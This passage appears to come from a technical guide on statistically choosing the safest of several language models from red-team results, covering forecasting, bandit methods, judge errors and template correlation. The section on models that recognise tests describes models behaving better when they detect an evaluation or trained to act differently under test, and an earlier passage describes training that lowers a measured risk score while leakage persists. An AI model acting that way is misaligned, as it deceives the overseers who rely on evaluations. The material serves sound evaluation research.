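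The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So most forecasts were useful but a minority were very wrong, and an evaluator looking at a single forecast can't tell which kind it is.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate with access to output probabilities. Without that access, the evaluator has to sample outputs repeatedly for each query. Jones and colleagues did this for one model with 100 to 500 outputs per query, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the elicitation probabilities measurable this way were much larger, which limits how large the error can be on a logarithmic scale. Importance sampling could estimate the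 smaller probabilities.

Angell and colleagues combined the two methods and made good predictions of the worst harm rates among unseen queries. But their unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the set they used for fitting, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both.

### Why forecasts are poor at ranking candidates

Jones and colleagues didn't compare the safety of different models, but their error figures imply that forecasts can't reliably rank candidates whose risks differ by less than the forecast error. Suppose the errors for two candidates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so that 68% are within a factor of ten. The forecasts would then rank the two correctly 58% of the time if one is twice as risky as the other (the CVaRs of Models A and B differ by this factor), 76% if it is ten times as risky and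 92% if it is 100 times as risky.

The closest direct evidence is slightly less favorable. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models would write more effective attacks for a given cost. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. They were right 79% of the time when the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100.

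Using the same queries for every candidate may help, because the candidates will then share some of the errors. Even so, the forecast differs from CVaR because it estimates how reliably the worst query produces one behaviour, not how severe that behaviour is. Forecasts are better suited to flagging candidates whose risk seems to rise steeply with use, so the evaluator can test them more thoroughly.

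### Training models to have forecastable failures

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses where the forecast errors come from. Some of the error is noise, whose distribution differs between models only in scale. Some comes from curvature, because the true tail may bend away from the fitted line. The forecast can also be far too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. Curvature and missing queries affect some models more than others, so they can make the ranking wrong even with a large test set.

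Their data suggest that underestimates can be much more common than the 34% that Jones and colleagues found. They took real user prompts marked as toxic and measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

No forecasting method can predict failures on rare queries if results on common queries carry no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the tasks into a small set for fitting the line and a large set that stands in for real use. They then update the model to reduce the forecast's error on the large set.

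In one experiment, users tried to get a password out of a language model. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a set of 44 prompts used for fitting contained none of them about 87% of the time. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. Training reduced the error by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to perform better reduced it by about as much. The worst failures also became less severe in both experiments.

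A model can become more predictable by becoming worse, so Schwarzer and Niekum's main method blocks changes that would raise a risk score. When they removed this safeguard and kept the split between the two sets fixed, the forecast error still fell, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method has so far worked only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly on artificial tasks.

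An evaluator choosing among finished models can't apply this training, but a developer might already have done so. Forecasts would then be more accurate for that developer's model than for the other candidates. The model may also have learned to lower the score used in training, so the evaluator should compare candidates on a different one. Schwarzer and Niekum ran such a check by looking for the password anywhere in the answer instead of only at the start. The original model leaked it in 388 of 8,064 answers and the trained model in none.

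### Running the same attacks on every candidate

The third approach uses information that candidates share. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out that results are correlated when models answer the same questions, whereas standard bandit theory treats the results of different arms as unrelated. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, so comparing models on the same questions cancels out much of the variation in difficulty.

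Suppose one model answers 81% of questions correctly and another 79%. If they answer separate random samples, the difference between one result from each model has a variance of about 0.32. If they answer the same questions and disagree on only 6% of them, the variance is about 0.06, so the evaluator needs less than a fifth as many questions for the same precision.

*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) adds this idea to successive rejects. Its algorithm, Synchronized Successive Rejects, gives every remaining model the same questions in each phase. The algorithm has no settings to tune, and its guarantee is stronger when the models are more similar. On 15 standard benchmarks, it had a lower average error rate than every other method tested and cut the cost of finding the best model by up to a factor of three.

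Whether pairing saves as much in red-teaming depends on how often the same attack breaks both models. The table gives the approximate number of tests per model needed to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.9% with a 5% chance of error.

| Share of the safer model's failures on attacks that also break the other | Tests per model |
|---|---|
| None | 51,000 |
| Half | 27,000 |
| 80% | 12,000 |
| All | 2,300 |

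Pairing doesn't reduce the number of tests needed if the models fail on different attacks, but it doesn't increase it either, so an evaluator with a fixed set of attacks should use it. Pairing is harder with attackers who adapt, because their sessions diverge as soon as the models reply differently. The evaluator can still give every candidate the same goals and opening messages.

Evaluators can also have the models choose their words using the same source of random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* shows that this lets benchmark comparisons reach the same conclusions with fewer samples. The method requires control over how each model samples its words.

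### Paired comparisons for CVaR

Lyu and colleagues compare average scores, and what follows is an inference about how to adapt pairing to CVaR. CVaR isn't an average of one number per test, but the total in the minimum formula is, once the evaluator fixes the threshold v. For candidates i and j on the same attack, the paired quantity is the difference in their excesses,

$$D = \frac{(X_i - v)_+ - (X_j - v)_+}{q}$$

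and its average is the difference between their totals at v. The difficulty is again the choice of threshold, because the right one varies between candidates. For q = 1%, the totals are:

| Threshold v | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 35 | B, C, A |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 34.5 | A, B, C |
| 30 | 30 | 44 | 33.5 | A, C, B |
| Best for each model (CVaR) | 10 | 20 | 33.5 | A, B, C |

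A common threshold of 10 happens to give the right order, but thresholds of 0 and 30 don't. The evaluator can avoid the problem by giving each candidate its own threshold and including the thresholds in the difference:

$$D = \left[v_i + \frac{(X_i - v_i)_+}{q}\right] - \left[v_j + \frac{(X_j - v_j)_+}{q}\right]$$

A pilot can suggest the thresholds, but a wrong one for the riskier candidate would exaggerate its risk. If the harm scale has only a few levels, the evaluator can avoid this by checking all of them, because the lowest total always occurs at one of the levels. For scores of 0, 10, 30 and 100, A is safer than B if A's total at v = 10 is below B's total at each of the four levels. Each comparison uses the average of a bounded quantity, so the evaluator can apply ordinary confidence bounds after dividing the permitted error δ among the four comparisons. If the evaluator chooses A's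 threshold from the same data, δ must be divided among 16 comparisons.

This gives a valid test for two candidates, but not a CVaR version of Lyu and colleagues' algorithm. Nobody has proved an error bound for eliminating candidates in phases while re-estimating the thresholds from the same results. Nor has anyone shown that such a bound improves when the candidates' worst failures coincide. Pairing reduces the number of tests but doesn't in general remove the factor 1/q.

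### Predicting results without running the tests

Evaluators can also run fewer tests by predicting how a model would have done on questions it hasn't answered. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. If models have similar strengths and weaknesses, a few numbers per row and per column are enough to fill in most of the table. This is called *low-rank factorization*.

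*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) combines such predictions with UCB-E, a bandit algorithm that always tests the model with the highest upper confidence bound on its score. The method identified the best model or prompt using 5–15% of the usual resources. The predictions helped most when the leading options had similar scores.

Predictions can be biased, however, and may then favour the wrong model. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, correct for this with a method called PULSE. Suppose a model has answered 200 of 1,000 questions, getting 150 right, and is predicted to get 640 of the other 800 right. Adding the predicted correct answers to the observed ones gives an estimated accuracy of 79%. If the model would get only 600 of those 800 right, its true accuracy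 is 75%.

PULSE picks one of the 800 unanswered questions at random, runs it, and multiplies the difference between the actual and predicted scores by 800. On average, this correction is 600 − 640 = −40, which brings the estimate down to 75%. The correction from a single question is very noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from many questions. It also gives the predictions less weight when they have been unreliable. With the best weight, the variance is at most 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

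In experiments on about 2,200 models, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. Using the predictions without the correction gave the worst results throughout, even worse than using no predictions.

Tolochinsky and colleagues cover only right-or-wrong scores on a fixed set of questions, though they expect other scores to need only minor changes. For CVaR, the natural replacement is again the excess over a fixed threshold, and choosing that threshold poses the same problem as before. Prediction also needs past data. PULSE was trained on the results of thousands of older models, and an evaluator with five candidates and a new set of attacks has no comparable data.

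Even good predictions of rare failures save few tests when used this way. All of Model B's failures are in a category that makes up 2% of attacks. A predictor that knows the exact failure rate in every category has a squared correlation of only about 0.1 with the actual results, because Model B resists most attacks even in that category. The correction method would therefore save about 10% of the tests. Drawing half of the tests from that category and reweighting them cut the number needed by a factor of nearly 28. PULSE chooses its questions uniformly, while Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, choose them adaptively, but only to evaluate one model at a time. For rare failures, predictions are probably more useful for choosing which attacks to run than for filling in missing scores.

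### When some candidates cost more to test

Testing a large model can cost many times as much as testing a small one, so the number of tests can be a poor measure of a budget. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) gives each candidate an index that is higher if the candidate looks good, has an uncertain score or is cheap to test. The method tests the candidate with the highest index next. It often found a nearly optimal candidate at 1–2% of the cost of full evaluation, and it can indicate when further testing is no longer worth the money.

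This method also ranks candidates by mean score. It assumes that the candidates are independent and that the average of each batch of results is roughly normally distributed. Rare failures violate the normality assumption because most batches contain no harm and an occasional batch contains a very high score.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, instead look for the model that beats each of the others in more than half of their direct comparisons. They prove a lower limit on the cost of finding it and give an algorithm that approaches this limit as the permitted error goes to zero. But winning most comparisons is a poor criterion for tail risk. If Models A and B face the same attacks and fail independently, B wins about 96% of the comparisons that aren't ties, even though its CVaR is twice A's.

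When comparing the CVaRs of two candidates tested separately with fixed thresholds, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to test each candidate in proportion to the standard deviation of its excess divided by the square root of its cost per test. If the excesses vary equally and one candidate costs four times as much to test, it should get half as many tests. Pairing requires equal numbers of tests, so when costs differ this much, the evaluator could run the shared attacks on both candidates and spend some of the remaining money on extra tests of the cheaper one.

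## Where red-team data break the assumptions

The guarantees for choosing a candidate assume that each test is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, that the score records the true harm, and that the test distribution resembles the one in use. Red-team data break all three assumptions to some degree. More tests can make up for some of these violations, but with others they only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong value.

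### Many variants of a few attacks

Attackers usually write some templates and produce variants of each by changing the topic, wording or language. If one variant breaks a model, others from the same template probably will too, so each further variant adds less information than an attack written from scratch would.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how similar results from the same template are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if all variants of a template give the same result. For a model with a 1% failure rate and ρ = 0.5, a failure on one variant raises the chance of failure on the next variant from 1% to about 50%.

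Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction for this to red-teaming. If n tests come in groups of m variants, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. For 3,000 tests made from 100 templates, m is 30. With ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 15.5 and the tests are worth about 194. At q = 1%, the evaluator has 30 results in the tail but only about as much information as two independent ones would give. A confidence interval that ignored the templates would be about four times too narrow.

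| Templates | Variants of each | Tests | Worth, in independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 194 |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 199 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 545 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

Testing ten times as many variants of the same 100 templates adds almost no information, because templates with this correlation can never give more information than 200 independent tests. Spreading the same 3,000 tests over 1,000 templates instead of 100 gives nearly eight times as much information.

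The correction is an approximation for averages, and Kaur warns against treating the corrected number of tests as an ordinary sample size. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. With the corrected number, 194, the bound rises to about 1.5%. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model because it describes the dependence between tests directly. For the same templates and correlation, it gives a bound of about 0.75%, which is half as high but still much weaker than 0.1%.

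Correlations can be higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, generates about 45 questions from each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, so the full benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widened the interval for a typical accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. When each rule counted as one observation, the difference was not statistically significant for any of the four closest pairs of top models. Red-team results may be less correlated than these, but few evaluators publish the information needed to check. Kaur reviewed nine published safety disclosures for leading models and found none that reported the dependence between tests.

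An evaluator can detect the problem by grouping the failures by template. If 30 failures come from three templates, the evaluator has found three weaknesses, and the count of 30 mostly reflects how many variants someone happened to write.

The usual fix is to resample whole templates instead of single tests when calculating uncertainty, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. For CVaR, the evaluator can draw 100 templates at random with replacement, apply the minimum formula to all their results, and repeat this a few thousand times. This use for CVaR is an inference. It works poorly if few templates contain failures. With three such templates out of 100, about 5% of the resamples would contain none of them and give a CVaR of 0. No resample could include a weakness that all 100 templates missed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard corrections for clustering can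 also fail in small samples. Of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

Dependence also affects the elimination methods. If the evaluator runs the templates one after another, the first elimination may be based on only a few of them. Shuffling the templates before testing avoids this.

### Attackers who learn

In bandit theory, a change in scores is due to chance or to the candidate. In red-teaming, scores can also change because the attacker has improved. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an automated attacker, reports that attack success rises clearly with the number of times the attacker can query the model. A harm score therefore depends on the attacker's effort as well as the model's safety.

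Suppose two models are equally safe, and an automated attacker's success rate rises steadily from 1% to 3% over a project. If the evaluator runs 3,000 sessions on the first model and then 3,000 on the second, the expected numbers of failures are 45 and 75. An ordinary significance test would usually show a significant difference between the models, and doubling the length of the project would only make this false result look more certain.

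If the attacker improves during testing, some ways of dividing the tests distort the comparison more than others. Successive rejects gives every remaining candidate the same number of tests in each phase, so if the evaluator mixes the candidates within a phase, they all face the attacker at similar stages of learning. Tracking methods can give one candidate most of the late tests, when the attacker is strongest, which makes that candidate look worse than it would have with an equal share.

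*Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means* (Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of drift in which all the arms' averages move up or down together while the gaps between them stay fixed. It shows that any fixed testing order can fail completely, because a shift that depends on which arm comes next can cancel the gaps exactly, leaving scores that carry no information. The optimal fixed-confidence approach behind the CVaR method also fails. A stopping rule that ignores the drift makes more errors than promised, and one that allows for any possible drift never stops, because drift could explain every result.

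Their solution is to choose the arm at random and weight each score by the inverse of the probability of that choice. If w_a and w_b are the probabilities of testing candidates a and b, the evidence from a test with score X is based on

$$\frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{a tested}]}{w_a}\,X - \frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{b tested}]}{w_b}\,X$$

where each bracketed indicator is 1 if the evaluator tested that candidate and 0 otherwise. The average of this quantity is the gap between a and b, because the common shift appears in both terms and cancels. The number of tests grows as K(σ² + U²)/Δ², where σ² limits the noise and U is a known limit on the averages. No method can do better than this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

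The method compares means, and the experiments use only simulated data. An evaluator could apply it to CVaR by fixing the thresholds and using the totals from the minimum formula as scores. For severities between 0 and 1, those totals can be as large as about 1/q, so the number of tests would grow roughly as 1/q² instead of 1/q. Zierahn and colleagues show that the error guarantee still holds when the gaps change over time, as long as the same arm is always best. This matters because a better attacker probably changes the gaps, by multiplying failure rates instead of adding the same amount to each.

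The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker discovers an attack that works on only one candidate, because the ranking of the candidates may then change during the project. For fully arbitrary scores and a fixed budget, *Best of both worlds* (2026) concludes that the problem is so hard that a very conservative approach, which in practice means dividing the tests equally and at random, is close to optimal.

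### Separating the search for attacks from the measurement

A better approach is to design the tests to prevent most of the drift. The evaluator can let the attackers learn in a first stage, then freeze the attacks and measure every candidate in a second stage, with new outputs and in random order. Second-stage scores then don't depend on when each test took place.

Fresh outputs also remove selection bias. Suppose attackers try 1,000 attacks once each, and every attack has a 1% chance of working. About ten will succeed. If the evaluator reports those ten as working attacks, their apparent success rate is 100%, but each still has only a 1% chance of working on a second try.

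The first stage must give each candidate equal effort. If attackers develop all their attacks against Model A and then run them on Models B and C, Model A will tend to look the worst. "Equal effort" should cover the number of queries, the time or computing power, and the attackers' prior knowledge and access. The evaluator then has to decide whether to run the combined set of attacks on every candidate or only the attacks developed against each one. The combined set suits a comparison based on attacks already in circulation, while separate sets are more realistic for a public model that people will target specifically.

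When candidates face separate attack sets, the search for attacks becomes part of the test. Kaur argues that a hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the last, count as one trial. An independent repetition has to start again with a different person or random seed and no shared knowledge. If four teams attack each candidate, the evaluator has four independent results per candidate, however many outputs the teams scored. Four results are too few to have a meaningful worst 1%, so the evaluator can instead calculate a CVaR from each team's frozen attacks, average the four, and use the differences between teams to judge the uncertainty. Each team should attack the candidates in a different order, so that no candidate always comes last.

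It also helps to know whether the attackers can tell a weak model from a strong one. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a reference model with a known weakness. If a campaign breaks the weak model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a failed campaign is nine times as likely against the safe model as against the weak one. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% instead of 0.1%. But if the campaign breaks the safe model 85% of the time, five failed campaigns are only about 7.6 times as likely against the safe model. Attackers who break every model therefore help little in choosing between candidates unless the evaluator also scores the severity of what they obtain.

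The evaluator can check for remaining drift by plotting the scores in testing order and repeating some of the earliest tests at the end.

### Fixed sets of attacks

Most of the theory assumes an unlimited supply of new tests, but many evaluators have a fixed set of attacks and use each one once. The results are then not quite independent, because using an attack removes it from the set.

Sampling attacks without replacement violates the independence assumption, but this is mostly harmless. It makes the estimate more accurate if the aim is to estimate a candidate's average on the attack set. After 500 of 1,000 attacks, the error from the choice of attacks is about 30% smaller than with independent draws. After all 1,000, that error is zero, and only randomness in the model's answers and the judging remains. Standard confidence intervals for averages are still valid, though wider than necessary.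 The difference is small until the evaluator has used more than about a tenth of the set.

The result then describes only those 1,000 attacks. PULSE and similar methods identify the best model on a fixed set, which is enough for a leaderboard. An evaluator who cares about attacks outside the set should treat the set as a sample and not claim the extra accuracy. At q = 1%, the CVaR on the set is the average of its ten worst results, and the ten worst in a second set of the same kind could easily be quite different.

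A fixed set of attacks can also be too small for a fixed-confidence method. If the method needs 25,000 tests and the evaluator has 1,000 attacks, running each attack 25 times produces enough scores, but scores from the same attack are dependent in the same way as scores from variants of one template.

Developers may also have trained a candidate on a public set of attacks. Kaur distinguishes between refusing particular wordings and resisting the underlying harm, and recommends reporting how much more often attacks succeed when they are new to the model. If one candidate does much worse on new attacks and the others don't, its score on the public set is misleading. The evaluator should then compare the candidates on unpublished attacks.

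### When most flagged cases are false alarms

So far we have assumed that the severity scores are correct. In large evaluations, another AI model usually assigns the scores, and even a small error rate causes serious problems when harm is rare.

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of tests, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless answers. In 100,000 tests, the judge flags 100 real failures and 999 harmless answers, which together make up 1.1% of the tests. If each flagged case scores 100, they fill the worst 1% of tests (q = 1%), and the measured CVaR is 100 instead of the true 10. A second model with five times as many real failures would also have a measured CVaR of 100.

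False alarms add up quickly when a test takes the worst of many outputs. With the same judge, a model that never produces anything harmful would fail 63% of tests that take the worst of 100 outputs.

A false alarm rate of 1% is optimistic for some tasks. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested AI judges on conversations with companion chatbots. On the harmless conversations, false alarm rates ranged from 3% for a small Qwen3 model to 90% for Mistral-medium3. The rate was 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4. Harmless companion chats may be harder to judge than plain refusals, which are the most common result in many red-team tests.

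Attacks make judging harder because they can produce strange or garbled text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance on attacked outputs. Attacks that sample many outputs benefited the most, since they gave the judge more opportunities for a false alarm. However, the study collected human labels only for outputs that an initial judge had flagged, which left out nearly all the easy refusals. Its accuracy figures therefore apply only to suspicious cases, which are the ones that determine the measured tail.

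Having the same judge rate an item again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one judge were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the most consistent judge, moving from ten ratings to twenty raised that number from 1.116 to only 1.123.

### Why a biased judge can pick the wrong model

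Judge errors preserve the order of the models' failure rates if misses and false alarms are equally common on every model, but can change it if those rates differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each, but the average measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge misses more failures on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. They also cite a report that judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. When failures are rare, the measured rates depend mostly on false alarms. If two models both fail in 0.1% of tests and the judge's false alarm rates on them are 1% and 2%, the measured failure rates are about 1.1% and 2.1%.

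Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that a judge with unknown error rates can rank the candidates correctly on a two-level score if it errs in the same way on all of them and flags bad answers more often than good ones. With three or more severity levels, even unlimited data may not determine the ranking.

The following numbers, which are not from the paper, show why. A judge labels 2% of Model F's answers moderate (10 points) and none severe (100 points). It labels 0.08% of Model G's answers moderate and 0.08% severe.

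| What the judge does | CVaR of F at q = 1% | CVaR of G at q = 1% | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything correctly | 10 | 8.8 | G |
| Labels half of severe failures moderate | 10 | 16 | F |

The labels are identical in both rows, and the judge treats both models the same way, so its output doesn't show which row is true.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*, prove a more general result for selection by mean. A candidate's true average score is the judge's average score plus the average difference between the true score and the judge's. If the evaluator never checks that difference, there are always two situations that produce the same judge scores but have different best candidates. Any method that uses only the judge must pick wrongly at least half the time in one of them, even with unlimited data.

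### Correcting the judge with human audits

Ao and colleagues show that having people check some of the cases can also give a biased failure rate. Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 tests on a model with ten real failures. The judge flags those ten and 100 harmless answers. People check all 110 flagged cases and a random 5% of the other 9,890, which makes about 605 audits. The ten failures are 1.7% of the audited cases, although the true failure rate is 0.1%. More audits of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias, because flagged cases would still be overrepresented.

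Ao and colleagues correct it by recording the probability of each audit and weighting each correction by the inverse of that probability. With F for the judge's score, Y for the human score and π for the audit probability, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[F_t + \frac{A_t}{\pi_t}\,(Y_t - F_t)\right]$$

where A is 1 for audited cases and 0 for the rest. In the example, the judge's failure rate is 1.1%. The audits remove 100 false alarms, each with a weight of 1 because people checked every flagged case, and the estimate falls to the correct 0.1%.

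Every case needs some chance of an audit, since only an audit can find a failure that the judge misses. At an audit rate of 5%, one such failure counts as 20 failures and would raise the estimated failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. If it scored 100, it would add 20 points to the CVaR at q = 1%. The estimate is right on average, but an evaluator with a low audit rate will usually find no missed failures and occasionally find one that changes the ranking.

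Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, repeatedly tests the candidate that looks best and its strongest challenger. It audits more often where the judge has been less reliable, and it stops when the confidence intervals no longer overlap. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), PP-LUCB picked the best configuration for sorting customer support tickets in all 40 trials and cut the cost of auditing by about 90%.

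*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. It combines the scores of several AI judges, learns which cases people should check, and gives intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. The judges can be biased and their errors correlated. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

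None of this work covers CVaR or rare failures. The support-ticket task measures ordinary performance, and an interval ten points wide is too wide to estimate a failure rate of 0.1%. Gao and colleagues estimate one average at a time and assume independent cases from a fixed distribution, so their method doesn't solve the problems caused by templates or by attackers who learn. The correction should apply to CVaR if the evaluator fixes a threshold and scores each case by its excess over that threshold, but no one has proved how well the whole procedure would work.

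Another approach, used in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), is to estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and adjust the pass mark accordingly. If the limit on the true failure rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 1%, the pass mark becomes a flagged rate of about 1.9%. The test also allows for uncertainty in the two error rates, but that uncertainty is too large when harm is very rare. With 1,000 harmless answers labelled by people, the estimated false alarm rate has a typical error of 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the 0.1% failure rate in the example.

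For rare failures, it is therefore usually better to have people check every flagged case and a random sample of the rest. The human labels need checking too. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the 100 false alarms, the failure count would rise from ten to 15. A second reviewer can quickly check just those 15 cases. The evaluator should also report the judge's errors separately for each candidate.

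### Harm that never appears in the tests

Test scores can't supply the severity limit or the bound B that the CVaR guarantees need. For example, 89% of evaluations with 12,000 tests would miss an outcome that has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in each test.

Kaur calculates how little clean tests can establish about very rare harm. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model's failure rate is at some level or half that. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure can't double the odds of the lower rate against the higher one. Kaur concludes that for harm this rare, evaluators should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

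A harm scale with a maximum satisfies the theory but gives all the worst outcomes the same score. To check whether this hides important differences, the evaluator can read every case with the top score and record how many people the harm would have affected and whether anyone could have stopped it. If the cases differ widely, the scale needs more levels at the top.

To account for outcomes that never appeared in testing, the evaluator has to consider what each model could do in deployment. A hospital assistant that can only suggest changes to a dosing rule has a lower maximum harm than one that can make the changes itself. The evaluator can also run simulations that deliberately give the model an opportunity to cause severe harm. These tests overrepresent severe situations, so the evaluator should report their results separately or reweight them.

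### Use that differs from testing

Red-team tests that find no failures don't set a limit on the harm a model could cause in real use without some assumption about how the tests relate to that use. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 0.01% of the tests and 10% of real use. An evaluator who runs 3,000 tests has a 74% chance of never trying that kind of request, but the model would fail in a tenth of its real conversations.

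Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Real attacks are a small part of ordinary traffic, so the harmful prompts may still resemble them. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do.

If the evaluator knows or can guess the mix of requests in real use, they can reweight the results by category. Model B, for example, fails on 10% of attacks from a category that makes up 2% of the tests. If that category made up 20% of real use, Model B's failure rate would rise from 0.2% to 2% and its CVaR at q = 1% from 20 to 100. Trying several plausible mixes shows whether the choice of model depends on the mix. Reweighting can't help with requests that the tests left out.

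The model can also change. Developers update commercial models, sometimes without notice, and a customer may add tools or instructions. The test results apply only to the version and settings tested, so the evaluator should record both and, where possible, prevent automatic updates. Small checks will miss moderate changes. By Kaur's calculation, an evaluator needs about 3,700 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%, and detecting a doubling from 0.5% to 1% is about as hard. Rerunning attacks that worked on one of the candidates is a cheaper first check, but it covers only known weaknesses.

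### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave better during the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, the model rates the one from a test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In all three families of commercial models, the newest model scored highest.

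These scores measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked. Some evidence suggests that models also make the distinction unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and prompts from real use.

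It is less clear whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and the resulting change in behaviour as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' mentions of being tested have little effect on what they do. It also describes experiments in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so the problem is possible in principle, and reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

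Even a moderate effect could reverse a ranking if the candidates differ in how well they recognise tests. Suppose two models both fail in 1% of real uses. The first recognises 80% of the tests and never fails in those, so its measured failure rate is 0.2%. The second recognises none and has a measured rate of 1%. The evaluator would choose the first model, and more tests would make that choice look more certain. Recognising tests can also raise the measured rate, because a model that identifies a test as a simulation may take harmful actions that it would avoid in real use.

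Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable check. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes remarks about tests of ability, such as following a word limit, from remarks about tests of safety. The total can change while the number of remarks about safety tests stays the same. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

The evaluator can check more directly by giving each candidate two versions of the same task, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as possible. If a candidate's harm differs greatly between the two, the evaluator has reason to distrust its other results. The evaluator can also build tests from real conversations, with the users' permission, or run the candidates on low-risk real work under close supervision. Researchers with access to a model's internals can adjust its activity so that it behaves as if it were in real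 use. This worked in one experiment, but only with a model trained to react to tests. Outside evaluators also rarely have this access.

### Which problems more tests can solve

The violations differ in how far extra testing helps. The table lists them from the most to the least curable.

| Violation | Effect of more tests of the same kind | What to spend money on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | Removes the error on that set | New attacks, if the choice must hold beyond the set |
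| Variants of the same attacks | Helps until the templates are exhausted | New templates |
| Judge error | Leaves the bias unchanged | Human audits with known probabilities |
| Learning attackers | Leaves the bias unchanged | Equal effort, frozen attacks and more independent teams |
| Harm too rare to appear | Helps far too slowly | Limits on what the model can do, and staged severe situations |
| Different use, or recognised tests | Makes a wrong result look more certain | Realistic tests and supervised trials |

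Ranking these problems by the size of the error would give a different order. A judge with many false alarms can make the whole measured tail meaningless, but a few hundred audits often reveal the problem. A model's ability to recognize tests may not affect a particular choice between models, but the evaluator can rarely rule out an effect. With a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to run a pilot to audit the judge and count the templates before paying for thousands of further tests.

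## A selection worked from start to finish

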